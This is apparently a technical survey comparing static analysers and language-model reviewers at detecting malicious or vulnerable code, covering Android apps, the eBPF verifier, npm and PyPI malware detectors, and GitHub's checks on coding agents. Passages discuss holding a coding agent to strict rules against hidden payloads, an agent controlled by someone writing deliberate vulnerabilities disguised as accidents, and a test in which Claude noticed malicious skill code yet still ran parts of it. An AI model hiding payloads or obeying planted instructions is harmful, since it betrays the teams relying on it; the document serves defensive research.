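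An analyser can report that a program loads code even when it cannot work out what that code does. It can also list every native library and every reflective call it failed to resolve. Capslock already does something similar for Go programs.

The more harmless programs get the same report, the less useful it is as a warning. Suppose a store has 1,000 apps, 10 of them malicious, and native libraries are as common as in the JuCify study. Flagging every app with a native library would flag about 7 malicious apps and 436 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged apps would be malware.

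How an app uses native code is a better sign of malware than whether it uses any. In 2021, malware could reach about half of its native functions as soon as the app started, while harmless apps mostly waited for the user to act. Ruggia and colleagues trained a classifier on features of this kind to separate malware from harmless apps, and it achieved an F-measure of 0.97. All the harmless apps were among the most downloaded in the store, so the classifier may have partly learned to tell popular apps from obscure ones.

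A tool cannot always report that a program loads additional code, because the call that does the loading can itself be hidden. Ruggia and colleagues found malware that uses native code to load more bytecode, which a scanner would miss if it checked only the bytecode for loading calls. To avoid missing hidden code, a tool has to report every loading call it detects, every reflective call it cannot resolve, and every piece of code it cannot analyse.

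### Google Play's rule on downloaded code

A checker can reject code it cannot analyse instead of reporting it. An attacker then gains nothing by hiding a payload in such code, provided that the checker notices that it cannot analyse it.

Google Play has a limited rule of this kind. According to Sun and colleagues, an app from the store may not change or update its own code except through Google Play's update mechanism. Google's developer policy also forbids apps to download executable code from anywhere else. It makes an exception for code, such as JavaScript on a web page, that runs in an interpreter with only indirect access to Android's functions.

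The rule restricts where code comes from, so an app may still load code from a file that the developer submitted as part of the app. If every developer obeyed, Google would have a copy of all the executable code covered by the rule before anyone installed the app, and could search it for as long as it liked.

Some developers will break the rule, and it is hard to enforce by static analysis alone. A scanner may be able to detect that an app downloads a file and that it can load code. But the server determines whether the file contains code, and it can send something harmless while Google is testing the app.

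Google could close the gap by banning all dynamic loading, unresolved reflection and native code, but that would remove a large part of its app store, including most of the games. A less drastic option is to let such code run but restrict what it can do. *Going Native* proposes this for native code, with a sandboxing policy based on how a large number of real apps use it.

### The eBPF verifier, which rejects what it cannot prove safe

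Linux has a much stricter checker for eBPF programs, which are small programs loaded into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for jobs such as filtering network traffic. A faulty eBPF program could crash the machine or expose any data on it, so the kernel refuses to load one unless a static analyser called the verifier can show that it is safe.

The verifier's main steps, which the kernel's documentation describes in more detail, are these:

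1. It checks the program's possible paths. It rejects programs with instructions that can never run or jumps that lead outside the program. Early versions also rejected every loop, but since 2019 the verifier has accepted loops that it can follow to their end.
2. It simulates the program along each path, starting from the first instruction. For each register (a slot that holds one value), it records whether the value is a number or a memory address, and the range in which a number must lie.
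3. It checks each instruction against those records. A program may not read a register that it has not set, or use memory outside the areas it is allowed to use. It may call only the functions that the kernel offers to that type of program.
4. When a path reaches a point that the verifier has already found safe under the same or broader conditions, it skips the rest of that path. If it has still not finished after processing a million instructions, it rejects the program.

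Suppose a program uses a number from a network message to choose an entry in a table of ten, numbered 0 to 9. The verifier rejects the program because the number could be outside that range. If the programmer adds a check that the number is between 0 and 9, the verifier narrows the range of possible values on the branch where the check passes, and accepts the program.

The verifier also rejects safe programs. Suppose *i* is between 0 and 9, *j* is 9 − *i*, and the program looks up entry *i* + *j*. The sum is always 9, but the verifier records a separate range for each number and does not track how the two are related, so it calculates that the sum could be anything from 0 to 18. Real programs run into less contrived versions of the same problem. Gershuni, Amit and colleagues (2019), in *Simple and Precise Static Analysis of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions*, call the verifier's false alarms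 and its trouble with programs that have many paths major barriers for developers. They built an alternative that tracks differences between pairs of values. It raised no more false alarms than the Linux verifier on hundreds of real programs, and it could handle loops, which the Linux verifier of the time could not.

The verifier has also accepted programs it should have rejected. In 2020 the security researcher Manfred Paul showed that it miscalculated the ranges of some 32-bit numbers, and in 2023 Google researchers found that it sometimes skipped checking an unsafe path. Either bug could let an attacker read and change the kernel's memory. Developers have fixed both, and many Linux distributions now let only privileged users load eBPF programs, so they no longer rely on the verifier alone to stop attackers.

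Even a perfect verifier would check only that a program eventually stops and does not damage the kernel. A program with permission to monitor other software can pass every check and still send what it observes to an attacker.

### Could a team hold its coding agent to stricter rules?

An app store has little control over how the programs it receives are written. Developers obfuscate their apps to protect them from copying, and they won't rewrite a game engine to make it easier to analyse. A team with a coding agent is in a stronger position because it owns the source code, so the agent has no good reason to obfuscate anything. If the checker rejects a change, the agent can try again without the team losing a customer.

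There is some evidence that agents can rewrite code so that an analyser can follow it. The agent that Rafieian and colleagues tested managed this in most of the Java cases they gave it. Its failures suggest that a team with a strict rule would have to grant exceptions for code that the agent cannot safely rewrite, and that a person would have to review each one.

A sensible rule might reject any change in which the agent's code loads other code, makes a reflective call that the analyser cannot resolve, or adds a compiled file or archive. The rule should cover build scripts and test data as well as the program, since the XZ payload was in neither the source code nor any file that reviewers would normally read. For Go programs, a team could partly enforce this by having capcheck fail the build whenever a change adds reflection, C code or the running of other programs to the list of capabilities.

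Dependencies are the rule's weak point. Popular libraries use reflection and native code for good reasons, so applying the rule to all of them would leave the agent with few libraries to use. Exempting them would let the agent, or somebody who had planted instructions for it, put the payload in a package instead. A compromise would be to apply the strict rule to the agent's own code and let the agent use only package versions that somebody has already checked.

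The rule would also need to deal with interpreters. A program that reads instructions from a data file and carries them out is in effect loading code, although it may contain no call that a scanner would recognise as loading. Many legitimate programs, including spreadsheets, work this way. The eBPF verifier can be strict partly because eBPF programs are small and can call only a short list of functions. A coding agent usually writes in a general-purpose language, where data and instructions are much harder to tell apart.

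## What does an LLM reviewer miss that static analysis catches, and the reverse?

To find out what each method misses, somebody has to run both on the same code. The largest such test used packages from npm. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, tried 11 tools on 6,420 malicious packages and 7,288 harmless ones. The harmless packages were among the most downloaded on npm, and the malicious ones came from research collections and public security advisories. (The researchers counted each malicious version separately, so the 6,420 come from 4,286 packages.)

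### Five of the eleven tools

Precision and recall in this table are the published figures. Most of the false alarm counts follow from them by arithmetic.

| Tool | How it reaches a verdict | Precision | Recall | False alarms on 7,288 harmless packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardDog | Pattern and data-flow rules | 97.0% | 89.9% | 179 |
| GENIE | Strict data-flow queries in CodeQL | 99.8% | 46.1% | 7 |
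| OSSGadget | Text patterns | 50.4% | 91.6% | 5,782 |
| SocketAI | A language model reads each file, then criticises its own reports | 98.2% | 44.4% | 52 |
| IntelGuard | A language model compares suspicious code with known malware | 98.2% | 93.8% | 108 |

Recall varies far more within each kind of tool than between the two kinds. The three static analysers range from 46% to 92%, and the two language model tools from 44% to 94%. Which kind catches more therefore depends on which tools are compared.

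Static analysis rules usually trade missed attacks against false alarms, as GENIE and OSSGadget show. One of GENIE's data-theft rules raises an alarm only if at least three different pieces of system information go into the same web request, so it misses a theft of two. OSSGadget matches words such as `curl`, the name of a common download command, even in a package's instructions to users, so it can flag harmless text.

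GuardDog does much better than either, and Guo, Liu and colleagues credit its data-flow analysis. But they also found that 2 of its 22 rules produced over 90% of its detections, one that looks for commands run during installation and one that looks for suspicious web addresses. Most of GuardDog's success here seems to come from these two well-chosen patterns. They tested the version built on Semgrep, which Datadog replaced in June 2026, so the current version could do better or worse.

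GuardDog was also fast, at 2.55 seconds per package. SocketAI took 146 seconds because it queries the model many times.

### Packages that only one tool caught

Guo, Liu and colleagues also measured what happens when two tools work together, and from those results we can work out how far their misses overlap. For GuardDog and IntelGuard, the 6,420 malicious packages divide roughly like this:

| | IntelGuard caught it | IntelGuard missed it |
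|---|---|---|
| **GuardDog caught it** | 5,542 | 231 |
| **GuardDog missed it** | 481 | 166 |

IntelGuard and GuardDog each caught more than half of the packages the other missed. But their failures are correlated, since IntelGuard missed 26% of the packages that GuardDog missed and only 4% of those that GuardDog caught.

SocketAI is a much weaker detector than GuardDog, but the two tools' misses are almost unrelated. SocketAI caught about 52% of the packages that GuardDog missed and 44% of those that GuardDog caught. Using it as a second check raised the share of packages caught from 90% to 95%.

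The results also depend on how a team combines the tools. If a flag from either GuardDog or IntelGuard is enough, the pair catches 97% of the malware and flags 258 harmless packages. If both must flag a package, the pair catches 86% and flags 29 harmless ones. To save money, Guo, Liu and colleagues suggest running GuardDog on everything and having a language model check only what it flags. This amounts to requiring a flag from both, so it would remove false alarms but miss the 481 packages that only IntelGuard caught.

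### Two tools with the same language model

SocketAI and IntelGuard both used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, yet their recall differed by 49 percentage points.

SocketAI gives the model one file at a time. The model writes several reports on the file, critiques them, and then writes a final report with a malware score between 0 and 1. SocketAI classifies a package as malicious if any of its files scores above 0.5.

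IntelGuard narrows down the code before asking for a verdict. Guo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection*, describe the steps:

1. A static analyser finds every call to a sensitive function, such as one that opens a network connection or starts another program.
2. Using a call graph, it works backwards from each call and collects the statements that affect what data the call receives and whether it runs. The result is called a slice.
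3. The model summarises what the slice does. IntelGuard then searches a collection of known malware for similar code and similar behaviour. The collection comes from 8,024 web pages by security companies, 4,420 of which explain in detail why some piece of code is malicious.
4. The model compares the slice with those examples and explanations, and gives a verdict. One malicious slice condemns the package.

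IntelGuard is therefore partly a static analyser. If the call graph lacks an arrow, the model may never see the code behind it.

Guo, Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to the retrieved examples and to three weaknesses in SocketAI. Its second round prompts the model to challenge its own malware findings, the model tends to score real malware below 0.5, and SocketAI reads at most 20 files per package.

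The examples cannot explain much of it. When Guo, Song and colleagues asked a model to judge npm packages without any, it missed 44 of 1,028 malicious ones, against 24 for IntelGuard. That is a recall of about 96%, more than twice SocketAI's. (The model without examples was apparently GPT-4o mini, so the comparison is not exact.)

SocketAI's self-criticism is not a full explanation either, because in the same paper the same three-round method caught 87% of malicious Python packages, more than GuardDog's 82%. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages* (Zahan, Burckhardt and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SocketAI, reported 95% recall and 3 false alarms on 5,115 npm packages with GPT-4. Three of its five authors work for Socket, which sells the tool, and the team mostly chose small packages. Guo, Liu and colleagues had to rebuild SocketAI from that paper because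 the tool's code is not public, and they warn that the commercial service may do better.

I would therefore treat the 44% as a result about one reconstruction of one tool, and as weak evidence of what language models in general can find.

Examples may matter more when the code is disguised. Guo, Song and colleagues used a program to disguise about 2,000 Python packages by renaming variables, rearranging the control flow and encoding the text. IntelGuard still classified 96.5% correctly. Without examples, GPT-4o mini got 53% right because it missed about 85% of the malware, while the larger GPT-4o wrongly flagged 62% of the harmless packages. But SocketAI, which also uses no examples, got 84% right, and GuardDog got 88%. Part of IntelGuard's lead over the two GPT models may reflect how poorly they did with that particular prompt.

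### What kinds of harm did each miss?

GuardDog caught over 94% of the npm packages that sent out stolen data or ran shell commands, by far the most common kinds. It caught only 7% of those that generated and executed code at runtime and 27% of those that inserted harmful content into web pages, two behaviors its rules were not written for. IntelGuard caught 98.5% of the packages that sent out stolen data and 62.5% of those that inserted harmful content into web pages.

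The 7% hardly affects GuardDog's overall score because only 149 of the 6,420 packages executed code in this way. That small number isn't reassuring, because attackers choose which method to use.

The npm study also identified 1,362 packages, about 21%, with no harmful JavaScript. The whole attack was a command that npm runs during installation, placed in `package.json`, the file that describes the package. Guo, Liu and colleagues call this a blind spot of every tool that analyses code. That seems too strong, because GuardDog missed only 647 packages in total, so it must have caught at least 715 of the 1,362.

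Language models can miss attacks that look like routine code, and even some that they describe correctly. In one case from Zahan and colleagues' study, GPT-4 wrote that the code collected sensitive information and sent it to a remote location, but gave it a malware score of 0.4, just low enough to pass. In another, an installation command deleted the files in a directory, and both models in the study described the package as ordinary development configuration. A third package sabotaged another program by stopping its download from finishing, but the code looked like a routine module loader and GPT-4 scored it 0.

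The older GPT-3.5 also produced false positives. Given a file that contained only the words "place holder", it reported that the code was probably gathering system information and sending it to a server. A pattern rule would not have flagged that file, which contained nothing to match.

### GuardDog helped to label its own test

Guo, Liu and colleagues started with 7,787 package versions that others had labelled malicious. Three experts checked every version by running GuardDog and OSSGadget and judging only the code these tools flagged. They discarded 1,367 versions as mislabelled.

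If a package hid its payload where neither tool flagged it, the experts could have seen nothing wrong and discarded the package. The test would then have excluded the cases that GuardDog missed. In the most extreme case, if all 1,367 discarded packages were malicious and GuardDog missed every one, its recall would fall to 74%. The real effect is probably much smaller, because malware collections contain mistakes and the final set still includes 68 packages that neither tool flagged.

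IntelGuard may also have had an advantage. Both papers have the same first author and share several others. IntelGuard's examples come from reports on malware listed in OSV, a public database, and many of the test packages came from OSV as well, so some of them, or near copies, could have been in its collection. However, Guo, Song and colleagues tested IntelGuard on 959 malicious Python packages from after January 2025, which they say were too recent to be in either its collection or the model's training data. It caught almost 99% of them.

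Near copies affect the scores of all the tools. Attackers often publish one payload under many names, and only 5,699 of the 17,285 pieces of code the researchers extracted from the malware were distinct. A rule that matches a payload once is counted as detecting every copy.

Finally, 80.3% of the malicious packages used no techniques to evade detection. The researchers attribute this to npm not requiring a scan before publication, which lets simple attacks work. That may be right, but the collection also leaves out well-hidden malware that nobody has found, so every recall figure above is probably too high.

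### One malicious package in a thousand

Nearly half the packages in the npm test were malicious. In real use the share is far lower, and precision falls with it.

Suppose a team scans 100,000 packages and 100 of them are malicious. GuardDog wrongly flagged 179 of 7,288 harmless packages, or about 2.5%. At that rate it would raise about 2,450 false alarms while catching 90 malicious packages, so only about 3.5% of its alarms would be right. The same calculation for the other tools gives:

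| What raises an alarm | Malicious packages caught, of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardDog | 90 | 2,450 | 3.5% |
| IntelGuard | 94 | 1,480 | 6% |
| SocketAI | 44 | 710 | 6% |
| GENIE | 46 | 100 | 32% |
| OSSGadget | 92 | 79,000 | 0.1% |
| Either GuardDog or IntelGuard | 97 | 3,540 | 3% |
| GuardDog and IntelGuard together | 86 | 400 | 18% |

GENIE's last figure is rough because it is based on only seven false alarms. The others may be slightly worse than they would be for ordinary packages, since popular packages tend to set off more alarms.

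None of these comes close to the rate PyPI's administrators wanted, one false alarm per 100,000 harmless packages. The npm test, with only 7,288 harmless packages, is too small to measure a rate that low. A single false alarm would put the rate at more than ten times the target.

For a team that used 584 packages, like the software company in the earlier test of a PyPI detector, GuardDog would raise about 14 false alarms on the first scan. Someone could reasonably check them all by hand.

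### Thirteen language models on Python packages

Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026), who had earlier sorted malicious PyPI packages into 47 indicators, tested whether language models can find them. Their paper, *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, covers 12 open models and one closed model, GPT-4.1, with five ways of writing the prompt and up to three temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is).

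In the simpler task, the models had to judge whether a file was malicious. Their average F1 scores ranged from 0.40 for Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, to 0.99 for GPT-4.1. Most errors were false alarms. In half of the configurations, more than half of the alarms were false, though the models rarely missed much of the malware.

Asking the question plainly worked best, averaging 0.74. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the average to 0.23. A model that called every file malicious would score about 0.18.

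This part of the study used only 10 malicious files, so missing one lowers recall by ten percentage points. It also used 93 harmless files, and no harmless package had more than 260 lines. With one of the prompts, Qwen 3 Coder's F1 went from 0 to a perfect 1 when only the temperature changed. GPT-4.1's near-perfect score is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the model would do on a large package or on thousands of harmless ones.

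The harder task was to name the indicators in each of the 370 malicious packages. Here the sample is larger and the results are worse, with an average F1 of 0.48. The models missed 59% of the indicators, and 30% of those they reported were wrong. These are some of the miss rates:

| Indicator | Share missed |
|---|---|
| A popular package's name with a word added | 97% |
| Loading a module by name while running | 97% |
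| A decoy purpose | 88% |
| Ignoring errors | 81% |
| Harm that waits for a condition | 77% |
| Hidden code execution | 34% |
| Running shell commands | 29% |

The language models mostly missed decoys, which are also hard to express as a rule. They did best on shell commands, which a simple rule can also find. Ryan and colleagues conclude that the models were largely matching familiar code. For example, the models often reported that a program was downloading a malicious payload when it only made an ordinary network request.

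Some of the misses had causes outside the models. A reviewer needs to know which packages are popular to recognise that another package imitates one of them, and the models had no download statistics. A static tool with a list of popular names can check this easily. Some labels were also wrong. In one package, the label pointed to a harmful command that the author had commented out, while the model correctly identified a different command that would run.

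Missing an indicator is also less serious than missing a package, because a reviewer needs only one good reason to reject a package. The models correctly named at least one indicator in 92% of responses.

The average F1 for indicators was lower for packages with more than 34 lines (0.38) than for shorter ones (0.47 to 0.49). One remedy is to choose in advance which code the model reads, as IntelGuard does. *CASHEWS* (2026) describes a tool for npm that first shortens each file. If the result is still too big, the tool sends only the three highest-ranked pieces to the model, which may leave out the payload.

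### Vulnerabilities instead of payloads

For honest mistakes, language models have a clearer lead. Gnieciak and Szandala (2025), in *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools*, compared three analysers with three models on ten small C# projects containing 63 vulnerabilities, such as passwords written into the code. Added up across the projects, their counts are:

| Tool | Vulnerabilities found, of 63 | False alarms |
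|---|---|---|
| SonarQube | 13 | 2 |
| CodeQL | 21 | 5 |
| Snyk Code | 42 | 15 |
| Mistral Large | 48 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 52 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55 | 19 |

The published F1 scores, averaged over projects, are 0.26 to 0.55 for the analysers and 0.75 to 0.80 for the models. Averaging this way lowers the analysers' scores, because a project in which a tool raised no alarms counts as zero precision. Over all ten projects, SonarQube raised few alarms, but 87% of them were right, against 74% of GPT-4.1's.

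The models named the right file but consistently gave the wrong position within it, so a developer would have to search the file for each flaw. They also reported some libraries as outdated when the projects used the latest versions, presumably because those versions came out after the models were trained. An analyser with an up-to-date list of library versions would not make that mistake.

Each project had at most ten files and about 5,300 characters, so a model could read all of it at once. Malicious changes to larger projects seem harder to detect. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, August 2026) found that six combinations of reviewing tool and model detected 50% to 60% of attacks when they reviewed each change separately.

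### Do newer models change the picture?

Most of these results are for models from 2023 to 2025, which are well behind the best models available in late 2026. The few tests with newer models are less direct.

*PyFEX* (June 2026) includes a comparison of methods for detecting malicious Python packages. GuardDog reached an F1 of 0.815, and GPT-5 reached 0.884 when working with Package Analysis, a tool that combines static and dynamic analysis. Without the static results, GPT-5's score dropped to 0.474.

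Another test used malicious skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. According to *SkillsMetric* (August 2026), static analysis detected 67.5% of the code-level attacks and Claude Opus 4.6 noticed 69.3%, but they did well on different attacks. When the attacker hid the payload inside other data, static analysis detected 93% and Claude noticed 56%. However, Claude was running the skills, not reviewing them, and in most cases where it noticed a threat, it still carried out part of the skill. A model asked only to review the code might do better.

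*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (November 2026) describes a detector that runs AI models from the sharing site Hugging Face and watches for harmful behaviour. GPT-5.5 then checked 10,000 models that the detector had passed and found a hidden command in one of them. A language model can therefore catch something that dynamic analysis misses. Static scanners can also find such files, but with many false alarms.

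A better model may also matter less than the system around it. *MalTotal* (August 2026) tested several models in the same detector, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro, and the differences were often small. Conversely, the same model gave very different results in SocketAI and IntelGuard. But none of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, which could be much better at judging what a program is for.

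### Which payloads does each method catch?

The two results in each row of this table often come from different tests, so small differences between them mean little. Ryan and colleagues report the share of indicators that the models named, which is a harder task than judging whether a package is malicious. The Android results come from the tests described in earlier sections.

| Payload | Static analysis | Language model | Caught by |
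|---|---|---|---|
| Sending out stolen data, npm | GuardDog: over 94% (Guo, Liu and colleagues) | IntelGuard: 98.5% (same test) | Both |
| Running shell commands | GuardDog: over 94% on npm (same test) | 71% on PyPI (Ryan and colleagues) | Both |
| Disguised Python code | GuardDog: 79% (Guo, Song and colleagues) | IntelGuard: 97%; GPT-4o mini alone: about 15% (same test) | Both, but only some models |
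| Payload concealed inside other data, in agent skills | 93% (*SkillsMetric*) | Claude Opus 4.6, while running the skills: 56% (same test) | Static analysis more often |
| Code built and executed while running | GuardDog: 7% on npm (Guo, Liu and colleagues) | 78% on PyPI (Ryan and colleagues) | Language model |
| Tampering with web pages | GuardDog: 27% (Guo, Liu and colleagues) | IntelGuard: 62.5% (same test) | Language model more often |
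| Harm that waits for a condition | Difuzer on Android: about 30% of its reports were logic bombs | 23% on PyPI (Ryan and colleagues) | Neither reliably |
| A decoy purpose | Untested | 12% on PyPI (Ryan and colleagues) | Neither, so far |
| Data theft in Android malware | FlowDroid with its default list: 14% of known flows | Untested | Static analysis, occasionally |
| Data theft through native code on Android | FlowDroid with JuCify: 9 of 9 test apps, but also both harmless ones | Untested | Static analysis, in small tests |
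| Code still on a server | DroidRA cannot examine it | Untested, but there is no code to read | Neither |

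## What happens when these tools check code written by AI?

Researchers who run static analysers on AI-written code nearly always look for vulnerabilities, so there is little direct evidence about deliberate payloads. A rule can look for the things a payload has to do, such as read the contact list or start another program, but a vulnerability is often something missing, such as a check on who is asking for a file. This probably partly explains why GuardDog caught 90% of malicious npm packages while the tools below mostly do much worse.

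The detection and false alarm rates below are therefore a poor guide to how well the same tools would detect payloads. The causes of the misses also apply to payloads, however. If an analyser has no rule for a library function, it will miss both honest mistakes and thefts that pass through that function. Somebody who controlled an agent could also have it write a vulnerability that looks like an accident. The results apply directly to this kind of deliberate harm, because an analyser would have at best its usual chance of finding the vulnerability.

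### Semgrep and CodeQL on 1,080 programs by GPT-4o

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared the two tools with human reviewers on code written for 108 Python tasks, each designed to provoke one weakness. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote ten programs for each task, criticising and revising its own drafts.

One reviewer read all 1,080 programs and recorded whether each contained the weakness its task was designed to provoke. A second reviewer independently labelled 108 of them, and the two almost always agreed. By their labels, 39% of the programs, or about 421, were vulnerable. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the published figures.

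| | Semgrep | CodeQL | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 54% | 34% | 30% |
| Precision | 52% | 67% | 76% |
| Vulnerable programs missed, of 421 | about 195 | about 280 | about 295 |
| Secure programs flagged, of 659 | about 210 | about 70 | about 40 |

The paper reports that Semgrep agreed with the reviewers on 65% of the programs and CodeQL on 61%, although the precision and recall it gives imply about 63% and 68%. Neither set of figures is impressive, because a tool that never raised an alarm would agree with the reviewers on 61% of the programs.

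CodeQL mostly caught programs that Semgrep also caught, so accepting an alarm from either tool would raise recall only to about 58%.

Semgrep passed 60% of the programs as secure, close to the reviewers' 61%, but only because its false alarms and misses happened to cancel out. Anyone who looked only at the totals would have thought it nearly perfect. This matters for other research because eight of the nine 2025 studies of secure code generation that Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed used static analysers to score the code, four of them without any human inspection.

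In one program that neither tool flagged, GPT-4o had included a check meant to restrict redirects to a single trusted website, but an address written in an unusual way could get past it. GPT-4o often presented this code as secure. When the researchers mentioned the risk of open redirects, the model found and fixed the remaining problems.

The labels cover only one weakness per program. Both tools also raised many alarms about other weaknesses, and nobody checked whether those were right.

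### Showing the model each alarm as it writes

GPT-4o never received the analysers' alarms. In November 2026, Lunghi and colleagues tested what happens when a model does. In their main method, Steering, a program runs Semgrep after every line the model writes. If Semgrep raises an alarm, the program deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alarm and a suggested remedy to the prompt, and lets the model continue from there.

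The study compared Steering with FDSP, which repeatedly repairs a finished program using Bandit's reports, and with Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its own code without an analyser. The models were DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and two older Qwen2.5 models.

The researchers measured security separately from the analysers, because a program rewritten until Semgrep raises no alarm will score well on Semgrep even if it is still insecure. Here are DeepSeek's results on RiskyPy, 73 Python tasks chosen because analysers tend to flag the solutions. The last column gives the amount of text the model generated, as a multiple of the amount without feedback.

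| Method | Programs that work | Programs judged secure | Both | Text generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 96.3% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 1 |
| Steering | 82.2% | 77.6% | 64.4% | 1.7 |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 9.8 |
| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 18.3 |

Steering made many programs more secure and broke some that had worked. Self-Refine did almost as well overall without an analyser, so the main advantage of Steering here was its cost. (It saved less time than text, because Semgrep had to run after every line. DeepSeek took almost 10 times as long with Steering as with no feedback, against 8 times with FDSP and 18 times with Self-Refine.)

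The security figures for RiskyPy are rough. They come from another language model's judgments, which matched those of each of two human experts on just under three quarters of a sample of programs. The experts agreed with each other on only 66%.

Neither Qwen model improved significantly. With Steering, the larger one's share of secure programs rose from 42% to 57%, but its share of working programs fell from 83% to 63%. It had trouble with repairs that required restructuring. For example, one Semgrep rule flags `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. Across all the tests, this rule interrupted the larger Qwen model 63 times. The model produced a working, secure program in 2 of those cases and broke a working one in 23. DeepSeek produced a working, secure program in 21 of its 33 cases and broke none. On a simpler repair, replacing an unsafe XML parser with a safer one, both models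 fixed more programs than they broke.

With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's programs on RiskyPy that worked and raised no alarm rose from 10% to 57%, but the share that worked and were secure rose by only 12 percentage points. Counting alarms therefore greatly overstated the improvement, which is one reason to be wary of using an analyser to check code that a model wrote with the same analyser's help.

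### Insecure programs that raised no alarm

RiskyPy is the most favourable test for an analyser. On SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 tasks with their own security tests, between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed a security test, depending on the model. Semgrep and Bandit flagged only 4% to 6% of those insecure programs. Many of the weaknesses had no pattern that a rule could match, so the tools produced almost no feedback, and no method did significantly better than giving no feedback.

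A third set, BaxBench, tests server applications by attacking them while they run. Attacks succeeded against 41% of DeepSeek's working applications and 39% of the ones that the analysers flagged, so an alarm did not help a reviewer predict whether an attack would succeed.

The most frequent alarm on BaxBench came from a Semgrep rule that flags a setting the task required. The setting lets an application accept connections from outside its container. The prompt told the models to follow Semgrep's advice only where it did not conflict with the task, but they removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases. The share of DeepSeek's applications that worked fell from 66% to 48%. Successful attacks also fell, from 32% to 22%, at least partly because attackers, like users, could not reach the server.

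Human programmers often ignore false alarms, which at least leaves the program working. Lunghi and colleagues suggest filtering out alarms that conflict with the task before they reach the model, or letting the model argue that the flagged behaviour is necessary. The models they tested wrote single files without the tools of a full coding agent. An agent that tested its own server might detect the fault, though a test inside the same container could still pass.

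### Attacking the program instead of reading it

A month earlier, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, had compared CodeQL with feedback from running the code. A counterexample is a specific input that makes a program do something unsafe. Their system, FALCON, looks for one as follows:

1. A language model writes five to ten short scripts for each function that the coding model changed. Each script calls the function with hostile input.
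2. FALCON discards scripts that fake a result, for instance by carrying out the dangerous operation themselves.
3. It runs the remaining scripts in an isolated environment and records what the function does.
4. Fixed rules look for crashes and 21 kinds of unsafe behaviour in the record. A language model judges the unclear cases.
5. If FALCON finds a violation, the coding model receives the input and the record, and tries again.

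This is dynamic analysis, so it can miss a problem that none of the scripts triggers. But a counterexample shows the model exactly what went wrong, while an alarm from a static analyser may be false.

Le and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini write and repair programs for 119 tasks in five programming languages, with up to five rounds of feedback. They used each feedback method's own verdicts to measure how much it seemed to help, then checked the programs with functional and security tests that none of the methods had used.

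| Source of feedback | Improvement by its own verdicts | Improvement on the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
| CodeQL | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| A language model reading the code | 16.0 points | none |
| A language model writing security tests | 11.8 points | 1.7 points worse |

With FALCON, the number of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 73 to 103. CodeQL's gain was small, about 8 programs, but it held up on the hidden tests, unlike the apparent gains from the two methods that relied on a language model's judgement alone.

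CodeQL helped little because it detected few problems. In a separate test of accuracy, it flagged 34% of the insecure cases and wrongly flagged 18% of the secure ones. On the same kind of code, GPT-5.2 flagged 72% of the insecure cases and 50% of the secure ones. FALCON's fixed rules did far better, at 97% and 2%, but the researchers ran the programs on the benchmark's own attack inputs for this test, so FALCON did not have to find the attacks itself.

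The gains were smaller in full coding agents that edited large existing projects. Le and colleagues tried four models on 186 Python tasks. With FALCON, the share of changes that passed the security tests rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, and slightly more changes worked. Even so, GPT-5.4 passed the functional tests on 71% of tasks but the security tests on only 25%. The researchers did not try CodeQL in these agents.

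### When GitHub scans an agent's code

GitHub, the largest site for hosting source code, has built static analysis into its coding agent. The agent proposes a change as a pull request, which other people can review before merging it into the project. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025), the agent checks its new code before it finishes the pull request. CodeQL looks for vulnerabilities, a separate scan looks for passwords and other secrets left in the code, and a language model reviews the change. The agent tries to fix any problems and then summarises what it did in the pull request.

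In June 2026, GitHub extended its automatic security checks to agents from other companies, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) reports that the checks have prevented "hundreds" of potential leaks and vulnerabilities since October 2025, but it doesn't give the total number of changes, so it is hard to tell whether that is a lot.

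The checks are on by default, but the people who run a project can turn them off. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026) gives slow CodeQL scans as a reason to do so. GitHub does not say that an unresolved finding blocks the agent's pull request.

GitHub has since added tools in which a language model looks for vulnerabilities or repairs them. They start at different times, and some only give advice:

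| Check | When it runs | What happens to a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks on an agent's code | Before the agent finishes a pull request | The agent tries to fix it |
| Agentic autofix | When somebody assigns an existing alarm to Copilot | Copilot writes a fix, reruns CodeQL and opens a draft pull request |
| AI Scan for pull requests | Automatically, on most pull requests | Reviewers see it, but it cannot block a merge |
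| AI Scan for repositories | When a user starts it | It joins the project's list of alarms |

Agentic autofix usually takes two to four minutes to write a fix, according to GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026). Rerunning CodeQL can confirm that the alert is gone, though the Semgrep experiments suggest that the flaw sometimes remains.

GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026) states that AI Scan's findings cannot fail the code scanning check, presumably unlike CodeQL's, which a project can use to block a merge. This makes sense if the language model raises more false alarms. But AI Scan covers several languages that CodeQL does not, including shell scripts and the files that define containers. Projects often use these files to build their software, which makes them an important place to look for a hidden payload. If a team relies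 only on these two tools, any findings in these files cannot fail the check.

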